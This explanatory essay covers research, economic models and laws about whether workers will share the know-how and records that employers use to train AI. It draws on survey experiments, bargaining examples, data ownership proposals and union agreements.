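In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each worker watched one of two animated videos, about two minutes long, on what AI can do at work, such as handling customers, filing expenses and making slides. Only one video explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of workers. Few people knew this already, as under 10% correctly answered all three questions about the importance of human examples in building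 AI before watching.

The researchers then asked how willing people were to share what they knew with their employer. The table shows the percentage who were unwilling. The last two rows cover only the people (about 60% of the sample in each case) who said their personal messages or prompts contained something useful to their employer.

| Unwilling to | Video without training data | Video with training data |
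|---|---|---|
| Give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Share personal messages about work | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Share prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

On average, the share who were unwilling rose by about a third, from 12.8% to 17.2%, but stayed below one in five. This average increase was statistically significant at the 5% level, but of the five separate results, only the one for documentation was.

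People who learned about training data were also somewhat more likely to say that, if monitored, they would make less use of systems their employer could see (22.9%, compared with 18.2%). There was little sign that they would work more slowly or less well.

These answers are only statements of intention, and it is easier to say no to a researcher than to a manager. The video may also have alarmed viewers as well as informed them, because it told them that employers own the data and that an AI system can keep using workers' expertise after they leave. The sample is a poor guide to closely managed work, since about 72% of respondents were managers and only about seven people worked in transport or moving goods.

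To test behaviour with something at stake, the researchers used a job that everyone in the sample did, answering surveys. They asked participants for permission to use their answers to develop an AI system that takes surveys. About 95% of those who had seen the first video agreed, compared with 92% of those who had seen the second.

A later version of the experiment, with 971 participants, found a much larger effect when money was involved. Of those who learned that AI could train on records of people's behaviour, including their own survey answers, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. These figures come from the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, which summarises a draft from March 2026. Giving up $10 is better evidence than a stated intention, but these people were protecting a sideline on a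 website and could refuse without risking their main job.

### What professionals agree to hand over

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 people who worked in human resources, marketing, sales or management to make decisions about material from work they had just done. Each participant handled a simulated problem from their own field. A salesperson, for example, had to respond to a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. Participants then explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. An AI model condensed all this into a reusable "skill", which the participants could correct.

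The researchers told half the participants that other professionals would reuse the material, and the other half that AI systems would. Thirty of the 31 people in the first group gave permission, compared with 23 of the 30 in the second. The difference is statistically significant but comes from only eight refusals. Participants made similar choices when asked to contribute to a repository that the researchers described as real.

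People were least willing to release their conversations. Among those who let AI systems reuse their material, 87% released their finished work and 65% their conversations. The figures were almost the same for reuse by other people, so the reluctance had more to do with privacy and missing context than with AI. Call centres, however, mostly store conversations, and agents seldom get to choose which ones.

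Five people in the AI group and one in the group sharing with people brought up the risk of replacement without being asked. The AI group also said that credit, and the power to correct or withdraw their material later, would make them more willing to share. Both mattered less to the other group. But even without such guarantees, about three-quarters of the AI group agreed to share. A company whose employees behaved the same way would still collect plenty of material.

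### Why Ann and Ben keep quiet

Cullen and colleagues use a model to explain why withholding can make sense. In the model, an employer bargains with each worker over pay this year and next. If they cannot agree, the job goes unfilled and normally produces nothing. But next year, an AI system trained on this year's records could do some of the work. The employer then has less need to reach an agreement and can offer lower pay.

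In the model, a contract cannot solve this for two reasons. Pay cannot depend on how much a worker reveals, because the employer doesn't know in advance what there is to reveal, and nobody can commit this year to next year's pay.

Suppose Ann and Ben each produce $100,000 a year and split it equally with their employer, so each earns $50,000. An AI system trained on one person's records would produce $40,000 in an unfilled job, and a system trained on both people's records would produce $60,000. The records are substitutes, meaning the second set adds less than the first.

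If both share everything, next year Ann adds only $40,000 to what the employer could get without her. Half of that is $20,000, so her pay falls by $30,000. The AI does no work in this example, because Ann and Ben are still more productive. It lowers their pay only because the employer could use it.

Now suppose either of them can keep the useful part of their know-how out of the records by working in a more roundabout way, which cuts that worker's output this year to $70,000. If Ben shares his know-how, withholding hers raises Ann's pay next year from $20,000 to $30,000. If Ben withholds his, it raises her pay from $30,000 to $50,000. This year's pay is already settled, so Ann does better by withholding in both cases, and so does Ben. But the employer foresaw this when agreeing to this year's pay, so each of them gets only $35,000.

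| Arrangement | Each worker's pay this year | Each worker's pay next year | Each worker's total | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Employer owns the records, workers unaware | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $260,000 |
| Employer owns the records, workers withhold | $35,000 | $50,000 | $85,000 | $170,000 |
| Each worker owns their own records | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |
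| Workers own the records jointly | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

When workers withhold, everyone does worse than if nothing were recorded. The employer would therefore gain by promising not to train AI on the records, if Ann and Ben could trust the promise. A law could make the promise believable.

### Why owning your own data may not help

Cullen and colleagues asked only the participants who had seen the video about training data for their views on data ownership and a ban on using their work data to develop AI. Most supported owning their data individually, though the paper gives the figure as about 70% in the text and 64% in a chart. Joint ownership and the ban each had 46% support.

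Individual ownership lets Ann take her records with her if she and the employer fail to agree. Her records then no longer weaken her bargaining position, so she has no reason to withhold. But the employer can still use Ben's records for an AI system that produces $40,000. Ann adds $60,000 to that and earns half of what she adds, or $30,000. Ben also earns $30,000, because the employer would still have Ann's records if he left.

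The employer pays them more this year. Having Ann's records saves it $20,000 on Ben's pay next year, and she gets half of that, which raises her pay to $60,000. But each still ends up $10,000 worse off than with no recording. The loss can be greater in a larger workforce. When three or more equally skilled workers have perfectly interchangeable records, no one person's records give the employer extra leverage, so it has no reason to pay a premium for them in the first year. Cullen and colleagues prove that in this case individual ownership always leaves workers worse off than no recording, however strong their bargaining position.

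Joint ownership removes the problem because Ann and Ben negotiate together. If talks fail, the employer loses both workers and all the records, which leaves it no alternative. Ann and Ben also share in any real improvement. If the AI could produce $120,000 in each job, total output next year would be $240,000 and each of them would receive $60,000, compared with the $50,000 they would still get under a ban on recording.

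The survey offers some support for the idea that workers undercut one another. The researchers asked people what they would charge to take a 100-minute survey that would help train the AI survey-taker. The average was $49 among those who had not learned about training data, and $37 among those randomly chosen to be reminded that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high.

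### When would withholding slow the machine?

The more colleagues Ann has, the less she gains by withholding. If their records already support an AI system worth $75,000 a job, and hers would raise that to $76,000, keeping quiet would protect only $500 of her pay next year. She would not bother if it took much effort. A lone expert could protect far more. The model therefore suggests that individual resistance will do more to delay the automation of rare skills than of jobs with thousands of interchangeable workers, such as call-centre work. In those jobs, workers would have to withhold together, much as more than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition to object together.

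Cullen and colleagues also assume that the employer can't have AI without its workers' records. Joint ownership protects workers only to the extent that the employer needs those records. If the employer could buy a general system that produced $60,000 in each unfilled job, Ann and Ben would each earn $20,000 next year whether they withheld everything, shared everything or owned the records jointly. Klarna's assistant, which relied on a general model and company manuals, suggests that some employers are already close to this position.

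The result for individual ownership changes if the records complement each other. If the AI worked only when trained on both Ann's and Ben's records, either of them could disable it by leaving, and each would still earn $50,000. Records from people who do the same job are probably substitutes, while records from people in different jobs may be complements. Complementary records could matter for companies building agents for office work in general, since they need varied recordings.

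The model also assumes that Ann has nowhere else to work. If a rival would pay her $45,000, her employer couldn't cut her pay to $20,000. But if the rival could buy the same AI system, its offer would probably fall too.

Individual ownership is also hard to put into practice. In the model, the employer stops benefiting from Ann's records when she takes them away. In practice, she could take her prompts and documents only if the company had recorded who contributed each one, and developers cannot reliably remove her records from a trained model. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that retraining the model without them is expensive, while approximate methods for removing them can damage the model's other abilities and are hard to check.

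Joint ownership is easier to enforce, because developers can delete a whole adapter tuned on a group's records. But if they have already used its output to train another model, deleting the adapter will not affect that model.

Joint owners would also have to divide the money. An expert's records may be worth far more than a beginner's, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause serious conflict within a union. They leave this conflict out of their model by treating the union as a single negotiator.

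### Training your own twin

Some workers may want to train a machine to do their job because it can make the job easier. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker who can teach an AI system to work in the worker's style. The employer sees whether the result is good but not how hard the worker tried, so it has to offer a bonus large enough to make effort worthwhile.

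Suppose an analyst's reports turn out well 80% of the time if she works hard, and 40% of the time if she leaves them to the AI. She would need $200 to make up for the effort of working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a good report by 40 percentage points, so the bonus for a good report has to be $200 / 0.4, or $500, to make the effort worthwhile. She then earns $400 on average, which is $200 more than she needs to make up for her effort.

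Training the twin can lower or raise the worker's gain, depending on whether it improves the success rate more with her effort or without it. If the rates rise to 95% with her effort and 45% without it, effort makes a bigger difference than before, so a $400 bonus is enough to make her try, and her gain falls to $180. If they rise to 85% and 60%, effort makes less difference, so the employer has to pay her $800 to try, and her gain rises to $480.

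She therefore benefits from making the twin better at working alone, though doing so could also lose her the job. In the second case, she earns $680 on average for raising the success rate by 25 percentage points. If a good report is worth $3,000 more to the employer than a bad one, her effort adds $750, which is more than her pay, so the employer keeps her. If it is worth $2,000 more, her effort adds $500, which is less than her pay, so the employer uses the twin alone. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that the risk is greatest in low-stakes work, such as making pictures for a blog.

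Making the work easier also reduces her reward. If training halved the cost of effort in the second case, the employer would need to pay only a $400 bonus, and her gain would fall from $480 to $240. A far-sighted worker may therefore hold back from training a twin that would save a lot of effort.

In a two-period version of the model, a short-sighted worker takes this period's pay as given, trains the twin as much as possible and may lose the job in the next period. The employer may still need the worker if the twin goes out of date without new examples.

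Algorithmic management would change this bargain. If software lets the employer see how hard the analyst is working, it can pay her $200 directly for her effort, and she no longer gains from training the twin. Close monitoring could then produce more records but make workers less willing to add to them. This is an inference from a simple model that nobody has tested on real workers.

### Laws on managing and laws on training

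American employers have wide freedom to do both. Cullen and colleagues note that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work. Under the "work for hire" rule, the employer also owns the copyright in what employees produce on the job. Legislators had reports and designs in mind when they wrote that rule, not recordings of employees making them.

California has recently gone further than most states on management. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, describes four new laws:

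- SB 947 bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire people without human oversight.
- SB 951 requires more research, and more information for workers, when AI causes layoffs.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bans AI tools that track or predict workers' emotions, and the collection of data from their nervous systems.

None of these bills, as Lansing describes them, stops an employer from training AI on recordings of ordinary work. SB 951 is the most relevant, but it helps workers only once they are already losing their jobs to AI. Under AB 1883, a call centre could not use AI to track how upset its agents were, but it could still keep a record of what they said to calm a customer, which is more useful for training.

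The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, has a rule that applies more directly to training. An organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not later use it for an incompatible one. A company that recorded calls to check their quality can't assume it may also use them to build a program that answers calls. Whether the new purpose is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the old one and how it could affect the people recorded.

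The rule has two large gaps. First, an employer can state from the start that it is recording people to train AI, although it still needs a legal basis. Second, the GDPR does not cover data that is truly anonymous. If a company could remove everything that identified Ann from a transcript, her privacy would be protected, but the transcript would still show how she solved the problem. An AI trained on it could still learn to do her job and threaten her pay.

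Consent gives workers weak protection. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that EU law treats workers too much like independent consumers. Unlike a shopper who can leave a website, an employee usually can't refuse a monitoring system without leaving the job. The GDPR lets each country set its own rules for employment, so protection varies.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, such as ride-hail drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive gives workers rights to information, human oversight and a review of decisions, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). These rights mainly concern management. The directive also forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional or psychological states, which keeps such data out of training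 too, but this ban does not cover the road footage from which a car might learn to drive.

Information rights have helped workers less than their supporters hoped. *Data Laws at Work* describes how Uber and Ola drivers used the GDPR to win landmark rulings on access to information about pay and dismissals, but could not turn them into broad improvements. The essay recommends banning harmful practices. Such a ban could forbid employers to reuse management records as training data, which would make the promise in Cullen and colleagues' model believable. The employer could still hire people to produce training data deliberately.

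Others would change who owns or sells the data. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) argued that the data people generate online should be treated as their labour, and suggested that a "data labor movement" could help them get a better deal. The Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, proposes laws to discourage "expertise theft" by supporting workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want journalists, researchers and artists to negotiate with AI companies as a group. If Cullen and colleagues are right about substitutes, the third proposal is the most promising, because ownership alone would leave people competing to sell similar data.

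### What unions have won so far

American unions have already bargained over AI, though not always over how it is trained. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* explains that the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also can't require writers to use AI. These terms govern how studios use AI rather than what they train it on, but letting writers decline to use AI could also limit training data, because an assistant can't learn from the corrections of writers who don't use it.

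The same year, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won terms that deal more directly with copying workers. Studios need an actor's consent to make a digital replica and must pay for it. Cullen and colleagues describe the contract as barring studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

An actor's replica is valuable because it resembles that actor, so the actor can refuse or name a price. Ekelhart and colleagues distinguish such replicas from systems that pool many people's work, which raise questions about replacement and bargaining power for the whole group. An assistant trained on thousands of support agents need not sound like any of them. A studio-style consent clause would let each agent withhold only a few replaceable recordings. The agents would need an agreement covering all the recordings to have much bargaining power.
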